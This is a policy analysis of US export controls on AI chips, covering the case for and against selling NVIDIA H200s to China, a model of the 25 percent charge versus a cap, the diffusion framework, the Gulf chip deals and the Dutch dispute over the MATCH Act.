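Chinese companies that can't buy from NVIDIA give their orders to Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips. Lowe (2025) reported in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* that Sacks wanted to take market share from Huawei by selling older American chips. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, claims that its Ascend chips now outsell NVIDIA's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

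Critics reply that Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, concludes on this basis that American sales would add to China's supply rather than replace Chinese chips. Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). The Chinese government can also reserve customers for Huawei whatever the United States does. Four days after Trump announced the H200 decision, Sacks said that Beijing had "figured that out" and was rejecting the chips, according to TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*.

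The premise will be stronger if Huawei's output catches up with demand, because each NVIDIA sale would then be more likely to take a customer from Huawei. The research group Epoch AI expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei's output until about 2028.

2. Sales keep Chinese developers on American software.

Developers who write programs for NVIDIA's CUDA software have a reason to keep buying NVIDIA's chips. Rich McCormick, a Republican congressman from Georgia, said that selling would let the United States "be the standard, rather than the beta", according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The United States has an advantage to protect, since Chinese companies train their models overwhelmingly on American chips, according to IFP, and Huawei's software is far less mature.

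Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress that China would not let itself become "addicted" to American chips. *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (Pottinger, 2026) quotes Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who said that the purpose of importing technology was to catch up. Wei's remarks don't show whether Chinese programmers would choose American or Chinese chips if they were free to buy either, but they were not entirely free in 2026, because Chinese officials steered companies towards domestic chips for running finished models.

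Keeping Chinese developers on CUDA also conflicts with limiting China's computing power, because it would take far more than a few thousand chips to keep many of them, and a million chips would also let them train much larger models.

3. Revenue from China pays for American research.

Huang valued the Chinese data-centre market at $50 billion for 2025, and Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the H200 could bring in $10 billion a year if China accepted it. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) called cutting American companies off from all of China "a cure worse than the disease".

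NVIDIA's size makes the argument weaker than it was. Its data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026, so $10 billion would be about 2.3 percent of a year's revenue at that rate. The company is short of memory and factory capacity, and more money from China would not quickly add to either. The charge also takes part of the revenue that is supposed to pay for research.

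4. Older chips do not close the gap.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, called the H200 "suboptimal" and stressed that China could not buy the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. The Center for a New American Security's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) opposes the sales but concedes that the American lead would still grow if American computing power kept tripling every year while exports to China stayed fixed.

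However, a company can buy more of an older chip. IFP estimated in December 2025 that an H200 provided about 70 percent as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as NVIDIA's B300, and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A Chinese laboratory could therefore build a training cluster as powerful as an American one for roughly 50 percent more money. If developers learned to train large models with 4-bit numbers, which only the newer chips handle directly, the H200 would provide only 20 percent as much arithmetic per dollar.

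5. The public gets a share of the money.

Trump said the policy would "benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The charge on NVIDIA's licensed sales in the October quarter could have been as much as $600 million. Kessler, the head of BIS, asked Congress for $301 million to enforce export controls for all of the 2027 financial year. He said in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. Even part of the charge could therefore pay for much better enforcement.

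But import duties normally go into the general budget, and Congress would have to decide to spend them this way. Without the charge, most of the money would have gone to an American company anyway, so the country gains much less than the government collects.

### How much computing power the sales would add

Whether older chips matter depends on how many China gets and how many it can make itself. The estimates below compare possible sales with Chinese production in 2026, measured in TPP.

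| Estimate | Possible sales (H200 equivalents) | Chinese production assumed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2026 | 890,000 | 390,000 | about 230 percent |
| McGuire, January 2026 | 1,000,000 | about 400,000 (implied) | 250 percent |
| IFP, March 2026 | up to 1,000,000 | about 250,000 (implied) | about 400 percent |
| Calculation from Epoch AI's figure for Huawei | 890,000 | 880,000 | about 100 percent |

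CNAS started from an estimate that NVIDIA had sold 4.3 million Hopper-generation chips by the end of 2025, and assumed that 2 million of them were H200s. It added AMD's MI325X chips, equal in computing power to another 97,000 H200s, and assumed that 85 percent of the total went to users in the United States. The volume cap would allow at most half of that U.S. share, or about 890,000.

CNAS estimated Chinese production by averaging two forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, while Bloomberg expected 600,000 and another 100,000 of a stronger model. A 910C has about three-quarters of an H200's TPP, so the forecasts are equivalent to roughly 230,000 and 555,000 H200s, which average about 390,000.

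Chris McGuire, a former State Department official at the Council on Foreign Relations, used similar figures in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*. He estimated that a million H200s would increase the computing power China installed in 2026 by 250 percent. A month earlier, before BIS announced the cap, he had considered sales of three million in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, and calculated that China could not make that much computing power in a year until 2028 or 2029, even on generous assumptions about Huawei. The calculation helps in judging unlimited sales, but three million is more than three times what the January rule allows.

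IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) assumes lower Chinese production and so finds a larger increase.

Huawei's output has turned out higher than these forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with as much combined TPP as 880,000 H100s. An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, so sales at the cap would roughly double the TPP China gets from its own production, instead of more than tripling it. The true increase is probably smaller still, because Epoch AI counts only Huawei.

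Huawei may have trouble repeating that output. Epoch AI's estimate includes 430,000 chips made with foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled, and 750,000 with slower memory that suits only some kinds of work. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. H200s sold in 2027 could therefore make a larger difference to China than the same number sold in 2026.

Epoch AI also expects NVIDIA to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, about 26 times Huawei's output. If China received 890,000 H200s from existing stock, NVIDIA's production would still be about 13 times the computing power that China gained from Huawei and the H200s together. Opponents of the sales can therefore correctly say that they could double what China acquires in a year, and supporters that the United States would still be far ahead. IFP's 2025 analysis found a much smaller lead, between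 1.2 and 6.7 times, but it assumed no limit on H200 sales.

By comparison, NVIDIA's sales in the October quarter came to about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Those chips would add about 9 percent to Huawei's annual output.

The H200's advantage over individual Chinese chips is also shrinking. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100. Its planned successor, the Ascend 960, should be about twice as fast as the 950, matching the H200 on paper. McGuire and IFP expected the 960 at the end of 2027, but Huawei has since moved the training version forward by nine months. However, Huawei's specifications overstate how well its chips perform relative to Nvidia's. DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C performed only 60 percent as well as the H100, according to McGuire, although its TPP is about 76 percent as high.

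Making new H200s for China can also reduce the number of better chips available to Americans. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a B200 uses eight. If memory makers can't increase production, the memory for 100,000 H200s could have gone into 75,000 B200s, which have 1.7 times as much computing power in total as the H200s. IFP therefore concludes that the United States would lose more computing power from each new H200 than China would gain. This argument doesn't apply to chips already in stock unless an American customer would have bought them at the price China paid, reportedly about $27,000 each.

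### The case against selling

Pottinger, McGuire and members of both parties in Congress made most of the arguments against selling. Their case has three main premises.

1. Computing power is China's bottleneck.

China has plenty of engineers, data and electricity, so opponents of the sales consider chips its main weakness. Pottinger reports that at a conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave a Chinese company at most a 20 percent chance of leading the world in AI within five years because of the gap in computing power. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said the gap might be widening. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly described computing power as its biggest constraint. In mid-2025 the United States had 74 percent of the world's AI computing power and China had 14 percent, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*.

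The usual reply is that a bottleneck slows development without stopping it. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. This is consistent with Lin's claim, which was about who would lead.

China's import policy is harder to explain. If computing power is so scarce, the government had a strong reason to admit the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Protecting domestic chipmakers is a more likely reason for keeping chips out than bargaining for better ones, and it is consistent with the shortage being real. In December 2025 McGuire called China's refusal of the weaker H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, but that explanation became less convincing when China kept out most of the better chips too.

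2. Money does not repay harm to security.

Pottinger compared selling H200s to selling China the propulsion systems that make American submarines quiet, which nobody would consider at any price. McGuire sees "modest commercial gains" for a few chip companies against large risks for everyone else. According to Mayer Brown, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that private Chinese companies were strengthening China's military by buying American chips. CNAS cites research that found nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms with no declared state ownership.

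A submarine propulsion system has almost no civilian use, whereas internet companies would use most H200s for ordinary business. Officials also argue that they can reduce the military risk. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress that BIS had screened buyers, refused some orders and made inspections a condition of sale, but he did not say whether any inspections had taken place. When Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, asked about nuclear weapons design and military logistics, Kratsios replied that China already had chips capable of that work.

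Kratsios may be right about those uses, but his reply does not cover military systems that depend on more advanced AI models. The IAPS brief *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* points to dozens of Chinese military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. If H200s helped DeepSeek train a better model, the military could benefit without using the chips itself, and screening the buyer would not prevent this.

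3. A government that earns money from sales judges them less strictly.

Critics have mostly made this argument indirectly. Oren Cass, an economist at the conservative think tank American Compass, told Congress that business executives who favoured "short-term profit" seemed to have reshaped policy. Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, accused Trump of negotiating away export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The structure of BIS gives some reason for concern, because it both decides on licence applications and administers the Section 232 programme under which the government collects the duty. Kessler asked Congress for $20 million more for that programme and praised the investment it had brought in.

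However, BIS does not keep the duty, and $600 million is tiny compared with the federal budget. Officials who want a trade deal with China or who listen to NVIDIA would have a reason to approve sales even without a charge. White House spokesman Kush Desai called the administration's export controls the most rigorous in modern history.

Decisions on the H100, which incurs no charge, would test whether the charge affects licensing. On security grounds, officials should be at least as willing to license the H100 as the H200. CNAS assumed that they would approve only chips that bring in the fee. If BIS rejected H100 applications while approving similar ones for H200s, that would suggest the money mattered. Officials could answer that they were limiting total sales, because licensing every newly eligible chip would raise the possible total to the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s.

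### A model of the charge

A simple model shows what a 25 percent charge does when one company controls the supply. Suppose each chip costs NVIDIA $10,000 to make, and the price Chinese buyers will pay depends on how many it sells:

Price = 50 − Q

The price is in thousands of dollars and Q is the number of chips in thousands. NVIDIA earns (50 − Q) × Q from sales and spends 10 × Q on production. Its profit is highest when the revenue from one more chip equals the cost of making it:

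50 − 2Q = 10, so Q = 20

NVIDIA sells 20,000 chips at $30,000 and makes a profit of $400 million. If the government takes 25 percent of revenue, NVIDIA keeps only 75 percent of what each additional chip brings in:

0.75 × (50 − 2Q) = 10, so Q = 18.3

| Policy | Chips sold | Price | NVIDIA's profit ($ million) | Charge collected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 20,000 | $30,000 | 400 | 0 |
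| 25 percent of revenue | 18,333 | $31,667 | 252 | 145 |
| $20,000 per chip | 10,000 | $40,000 | 100 | 200 |

The 25 percent charge reduces sales by about 8 percent. NVIDIA loses $148 million and the government gains $145 million, so the charge mostly transfers money from the company to the government. Their combined gain falls from $400 million to $397 million. The transfer is worth somewhat more to Americans because some of NVIDIA's shareholders live abroad, but lower profits also reduce the company's income tax.

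The country's gain is therefore about $20,000 a chip without the charge and $21,700 with it. The 25 percent charge changes whether the sales are worthwhile only if each chip does between $20,000 and $21,700 worth of harm. If each does $15,000 worth, for example, the sales are worthwhile even without the charge, and if each does $30,000 worth, they are not worthwhile even with it.

A larger charge can make sales worthwhile over a wider range of harms. Suppose each chip does $20,000 of harm. Without a charge, the harm cancels out the country's whole $400 million gain. With a charge of $20,000 a chip, NVIDIA sells only to the buyers who value the chips most, and the country gains $300 million against $200 million of harm. Setting the charge equal to the harm works in the same way for any harm below $40,000 a chip, the level at which even the first sale is not worthwhile.

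In the model, the charge of 25 percent of revenue collects about $7,900 a chip but reduces sales only as much as a flat charge of $3,333 a chip would. NVIDIA could avoid part of the percentage charge by raising its price and selling fewer chips, but it would give up profitable sales, so it mostly absorbs the charge. The 25 percent charge is therefore a suitable way to make the seller take account of harm only if the harm is quite small.

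These results depend on the assumptions:

| Change to the model | Sales without charge | Sales with charge | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 18,333 | 8 percent |
| NVIDIA has already made the chips and has no other buyer | 25,000 | 25,000 | None |
| China admits only 10,000 chips | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |
| Customs officials value each chip at its $10,000 cost | 20,000 | 18,750 | 6 percent |
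| Competition means nobody will pay more than $20,000 | 20,000 | 13,333 | 33 percent |
| Each H200 uses capacity worth another $20,000 to NVIDIA | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 percent |

Once NVIDIA has paid for the chips, it makes the most profit by selling the number that brings in the most revenue, even if the government takes a quarter of that revenue. NVIDIA is in a similar position with its existing stock for China.

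The row on competition assumes that the price falls by $250 for each additional thousand chips, so that sales start at the same level. It suggests that the charge will matter more as Huawei's chips improve. A charge meant to restrain sales would then also send more customers to Huawei, which Sacks wanted to avoid.

In the last row, the full cost of an H200 is $30,000, which includes the profit NVIDIA gives up by not making something else. If memory is scarce, each H200 takes the place of three-quarters of a B200. If NVIDIA could earn a profit of about $27,000 on each B200, it would give up about $20,000 for every H200 it made. The charge then halves its sales to China. This case may be closer to NVIDIA's position when it has to make new H200s, and it helps explain why the company reportedly moved production capacity from the H200 to its Vera Rubin chips in March 2026.

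### When a cap is safer than a charge

Weitzman's rule that a cap is safer when harm rises steeply can be written as a formula. If benefits and harms change at a steady rate, and officials set each policy as well as they can, then:

Advantage of a charge over a cap = σ² × (b − d) ÷ 2b²

Here σ² measures the uncertainty about demand, b is how quickly the benefit of one more sale falls as sales grow, and d is how quickly the harm of one more sale rises. A charge is better than a cap if d is smaller than b, and worse if d is larger. Greater uncertainty makes the choice matter more but does not change which policy is better.

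Suppose demand in the NVIDIA model is equally likely to be weak or strong. The highest price any buyer will pay is $40,000 if demand is weak and $60,000 if it is strong. The next table compares a steady harm of $20,000 per chip with a sudden harm that occurs only if China gets more than 12,000 chips, perhaps because that many would complete a dangerously powerful cluster.

| Type of harm | Policy | Sales if demand is weak | Sales if demand is strong | Average gain after harm ($ million) |
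|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $20,000 charge | 5,000 | 15,000 | 125 |
| Steady | Cap of 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Sudden, above 12,000 | $26,000 charge | 2,000 | 12,000 | 256 |
| Sudden, above 12,000 | Cap of 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 336 |

With steady harm, the charge is better because sales rise when they are more valuable. With sudden harm, a $20,000 charge would let sales reach 15,000 when demand is strong, causing the harm officials were trying to prevent. They would have to set the charge high enough to keep sales at 12,000 even then, and so would lose many harmless sales when demand is weak. The cap avoids the harm whether demand is strong or weak, and allows more trade.

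Competition with American cloud companies probably grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips sold, which favours a charge. The risk from training the most advanced models is closer to a sudden jump, because a laboratory needs a large cluster to train them. IAPS, an AI policy institute, estimates that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as the American company xAI had at its Colossus 2 data centre in March 2026. Mast argued in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026) that AI helps to improve other AI, so that "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead". If so, the harm from additional chips could rise steeply when they go to a country close to the lead.

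By contrast, some military uses, such as designing a weapon or running a finished model for a command centre, may take only a few thousand chips, so the first ones sold do most of the harm. Cutting sales from 900,000 chips to 450,000 would then achieve little. A charge wouldn't help much either, since an army would probably pay it. Officials would have to keep the chips away from those users altogether, which requires effective screening or a ban.

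The risk from training therefore supports a cap, but not necessarily the one in the January rule. Bureau of Industry and Security officials wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, so they tied exports to American sales. The resulting limit of about 890,000 chips is more than three times the number that IAPS thinks would match Colossus 2. It would also grow if officials applied the formula to newer products. McGuire calculates that half of American sales of the GB300, a Blackwell product, could reach 2.5 million chips in 2027, enough to increase the computing power China installed that year by more than 1,000 percent.

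A limit for each company would fit the training risk better, because ten laboratories with 28,000 chips each can't do what one can with 280,000. American licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips per buyer. But Chinese companies could pool their chips or rent them to one another, and the cluster size that matters keeps changing. McGuire estimates that the computing power used for the largest training runs grows 4.2 times a year. A fixed cap would therefore become stricter than necessary to keep Chinese companies from matching the leaders. It would also become too loose to keep them from reaching a particular ability, because better training methods would let them do so with fewer chips.

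### Whether officials could calculate the right charge

To match the charge to the harm, officials would need to estimate how much the chips raise the probability of a bad outcome, how much that outcome would cost, and how much computing power China would get without them. The first estimate is the hardest. If 890,000 H200s slightly raised the chance of a military or economic disaster that would cost the United States $1 trillion, officials would have to estimate the size of that increase.

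| Increase in the probability of a $1 trillion loss | Expected harm | Matching charge per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $1 billion | about $1,100 |
| 1 percentage point | $10 billion | about $11,200 |
| 5 percentage points | $50 billion | about $56,200 |

At the reported price of $27,000, a full 25 percent charge would be $6,750. That is six times the matching charge on the first row and far below those on the other rows. The matching charge on the last row is more than twice the price of the chip. Nobody has good enough evidence to say which row is closest to the truth. The $1 trillion is also an assumption, and people disagree about whether a dollar figure can represent deaths in a war or the loss of political freedom.

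Officials need to know the harm to set the right cap as well as the right charge, so this uncertainty alone does not favour a cap. Even if they refuse to put a price on the harm, they still have to judge whether it exceeds the gain, which is about $20,000 a chip in the NVIDIA model. Licensing the chips freely implies that the harm is smaller than the gain, and banning them implies that it is larger.

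Officials could more easily estimate how much harm would cancel out the gain from a sale, and then judge whether the actual harm is likely to be greater. If 890,000 chips each brought a gain of $20,000, the total gain would be $17.8 billion. If the potential harm were a $1 trillion loss, the sales would stop being worthwhile once they raised the probability of that loss by more than about 1.8 percentage points. Pottinger would presumably put the increase well above that and Sacks well below it, and the 25 percent charge would hardly change either man's conclusion.

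## Terms for allied and partner states

American officials want AI accelerators sold to most countries outside China, provided the chips stay where they were sent. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to set worldwide terms in one regulation, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The Trump administration dropped it four months later and began negotiating with individual governments, some of which promised large investments in the United States. Washington has also pressed its allies to withhold chipmaking tools from China, which led to an open dispute with the Netherlands in late 2026.

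### The diffusion framework

The Biden administration wanted to avoid offshoring a critical technology while ensuring that the world's AI "runs on American rails", according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It also worried about chips reaching China through third countries, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains.

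The regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), divided the world into three groups:

- **Close allies:** Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and 11 other European countries. Companies based there could buy chips for use in any of these countries without a licence, after signing a promise not to pass them on.
- **Arms-embargoed countries:** China, Russia, Iran and 19 others, plus Macau. Applications faced a presumption of denial.
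- **The middle group:** everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Officials would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap, and then refuse them.

Each country in the middle group had the same cap for 2025 to 2027, a combined TPP of 790 million. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap allowed:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 49,900 chips

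A country that bought NVIDIA's newer B300, with a TPP of 56,000, would reach the same cap with about 14,100 chips. Malta, with about half a million people, had the same cap as India, with 1.4 billion.

Several routes allowed more chips:

| Route | Limit (TPP) | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
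| National cap after a government agreement with Washington | up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| One nationally approved operator in one country, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Approved operators were data-centre companies that BIS had vetted in advance. Their chips did not count towards the national cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A company from the United States or a close ally could apply for "universal" approval, which let it build in many countries. A company with this approval could put up to 7 percent of its computing power in any one middle-group country, and up to 25 percent in total outside the United States and its close allies. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

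An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of 2 million H200s could therefore have installed 140,000 of them in Poland, nearly three times the cap that all Polish companies without approval would have shared. The framework would have given middle-group countries plenty of access to computing power, but American companies would have owned much of the hardware.

Approved operators had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security, and have an outside assessor certify this every year. Their server rooms could not have windows. They had to stop relying on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, and report their chip inventories twice a year. An operator with national approval also had to show how it could prove that its chips had stayed in the country. One method was to time a chip's replies to a secure server nearby. A reply within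 two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

### Objections from the middle group

The middle group included 17 members of the European Union, among them Poland, Austria, Portugal and Greece, while the other ten counted as close allies. Members of the European Parliament objected that this divided the EU's single market, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). A German company could buy chips for a data centre in Berlin without a licence, but a Polish company building in the same city could not, because the exemption depended on where the buyer had its headquarters as well as where it put the chips.

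In the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the two European Commission members argued that Europe was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) complained that the framework treated NATO allies unequally. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported that researchers and officials feared the framework would disrupt plans to train models on European supercomputers.

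The caps were probably too high to affect most of these countries at first, but they could have affected the EU's plans, announced in February 2025, for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One gigafactory in Poland using H200s would have exceeded even the doubled cap. The operator could have avoided the cap by getting national approval, but only if Poland and the United States had reached an agreement first, so a project on an ally's own soil would still have needed American permission.

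### The rescission of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the framework. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the framework would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce the rule, and the department promised a replacement.

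The framework remained in the regulations for at least another year. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision requested by Senator Elizabeth Warren, found that the department had not completed the steps needed to repeal it. GAO also concluded that the promise not to enforce the framework was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress. Companies that sold chips to the middle group were relying on a press release, which officials could reverse much more easily than a regulation.

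After the announcement, the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* noted speculation that the administration would bring chips into its trade talks. The administration soon did so with the EU. In an August 2025 joint statement, the EU said it would buy $40 billion worth of American AI chips and adopt US security standards to keep technology from "destinations of concern", according to The Asia Business Daily's *EU Appears to Agree with US to Block AI Chip Transfers*. At $30,000 each, that would be about 1.3 million chips. The pledge probably required little extra spending, since European companies already wanted the chips.

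### The Gulf agreements

The largest individual deals were with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which had money and cheap energy for data centres but also close commercial ties to China. Both had needed licences for advanced chips since October 2023. President Trump announced agreements with them during a visit in May 2025.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Main local buyer | G42 | Humain |
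| Planned chips | Up to 500,000 a year, a fifth of them for G42 | 18,000 at first, and several hundred thousand over five years |
| Chips authorised for the local buyer in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent |
| General investment pledge | $1.4 trillion over ten years | $600 billion, later raised to almost $1 trillion |

The figure of 500,000 chips a year came from a Reuters report on a preliminary agreement with the UAE. Most of the chips would go to American companies operating there, and G42 would get 100,000 a year. If each of G42's chips had the TPP of a B300, one year's share would total 5.6 billion TPP, more than the diffusion framework would have let an approved operator accumulate in one country by the end of 2027.

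Actual approvals were much smaller. The 35,000 chips that the Commerce Department authorised for G42 in November 2025 would have a combined TPP of about 2 billion, two and a half times the old national cap. The department required G42 and Humain to meet security and reporting conditions but did not publish the details. The UAE had also promised to align its national security rules with American ones and to guard against diversion. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

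These conditions cover some of the same risks as the diffusion framework, but outsiders can't easily compare them. The framework's standard was public, so anyone could check whether a company in another country had to meet it. The Gulf terms depended on negotiation, and a government that got a worse deal could not point to a published rule.

### Whether an investment pledge is a price

The UAE agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it was getting at home. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that officials had issued the first licences under the agreement after the UAE made plans for matching investments. This is good evidence that the licences depended partly on the investment, so in this respect the pledge worked like a price.

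The cost of an investment pledge is harder to judge. Suppose an Emirati fund puts $1 billion into American data centres that earn 6 percent a year, when it could have earned 8 percent elsewhere. It gives up $20 million a year, which over ten years is worth about $134 million today. If the fund pledges that $1 billion in return for buying $1 billion of chips, the pledge costs it about as much as a 13 percent charge on the chips. If the American data centres also earn 8 percent, the pledge costs the fund nothing.

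The real cost may well be near the lower end. MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund, joined the American data-centre project Stargate in January 2025, four months before the chip agreement, so Emirati investors already wanted such assets. The headline pledge is also hard to take literally, because it comes to $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's annual output.

Unlike the 25 percent charge on chips for China, a pledge also affects both governments' incentives after the sale. American courts and officials can act against Emirati data centres in the United States, which gives the UAE a reason to keep its promises about diversion. But American officials who want the investment to continue may also be slower to punish a breach.

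### Attempts at a general replacement

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI technology abroad. The aim was for other countries to adopt American technology, standards and governance models, according to the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). The resulting American AI Exports Program began in October, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) invited comments until 28 November.

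Companies form consortia to offer packages that include chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications. Officials then choose which packages to promote. CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* reports that the Commerce Department wanted a "menu" of priority packages for allies and partners. Chosen consortia can get diplomatic help and finance from bodies such as the Export-Import Bank, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, which supports the programme.

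The programme does not replace export licences. Its main effect on price would be to lower buyers' costs, the opposite of the charge on chips for China. If a government bank lent a foreign buyer $1 billion at two percentage points below the market rate, the buyer would save $20 million in interest in the first year.

In February 2026 the Commerce Department sent the White House a draft rule meant to replace parts of the diffusion framework. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes the official plan for a "more streamlined framework". But Bloomberg Government reported that the draft would have required American approval for chip exports to anywhere in the world. The draft might also have tied orders of 200,000 chips or more to investment or security guarantees. The department withdrew it on 13 March. According to Tom's Hardware, an official described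 it as an early draft, and the administration was still working on new rules.

The rule that BIS did issue, in November 2026, went back to requiring licences for particular groups of countries. It extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, as Morrison Foerster explain. Qualifying American companies can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the seller reports the shipments, but a Malaysian company building the same data centre now needs one.

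The new requirement applied to Malaysia and Thailand even though both had signed trade agreements with the United States a year earlier. Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership* linked those agreements to supplies of minerals for chips and data centres.

A different kind of agreement would make access to chips depend on AI safety. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of powerful AI models. He compared this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Enforcement might be easier for chips, because many steps in their production have only one to three suppliers, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has at least six. Belfield expected such institutions to take years or decades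 to build. The United States would also have to let an international body influence who gets its chips, which it has not done in any of the deals since 2025.

### Asking allies to refuse China

American controls on chipmaking tools depend heavily on the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and Japanese companies make many other essential tools. The Dutch government never let ASML sell China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. In 2023, after talks with Washington, Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment, and the Netherlands began requiring them for the more advanced of ASML's previous-generation machines. The Netherlands extended its controls to two older models in 2024.

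Many American politicians thought this still allowed too much to be sold. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable controls on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to the allies' equipment, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a ban on servicing would also affect machines that Chinese factories already own.

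The United States can restrict sales of foreign chipmaking machines because they contain American technology. ASML, for example, gets its light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego. Even if Dutch law allowed ASML to make a sale, the sale might still break American law.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". He wanted the measure taken out of the annual US defence bill because including it there made it much more likely to pass. Xinhua, a Chinese state agency that reported his remarks, has an obvious interest in a quarrel between allies, but Stan (2026) also described Dutch opposition in *Dutch minister says US chip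 curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. Ten Dutch members of parliament asked their government to press the European Commission to reject the bill publicly.

The Dutch did not get what they wanted at first. The defence bill text released on 8 December 2026 included the MATCH Act, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. Chris McGuire, the former official who opposes H200 sales, told them that the act's sponsors had softened it, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can currently buy. The House of Representatives had not yet voted on the bill.

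In CoCom, every member had a veto. Under the MATCH Act, Washington alone would judge whether an ally's controls were strict enough.

The request is awkward because the United States was licensing H200s for China while asking a Dutch company to give up sales there. American officials can defend the difference with the Bucy report's argument that the means of making a product matter more than the product. But the American policy lets NVIDIA earn money from China, while under the MATCH Act ASML would lose Chinese sales without compensation. A joint ban has one commercial advantage for the Dutch, since it would stop Japanese competitors from taking ASML's Chinese customers.

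### Access that Washington can withdraw

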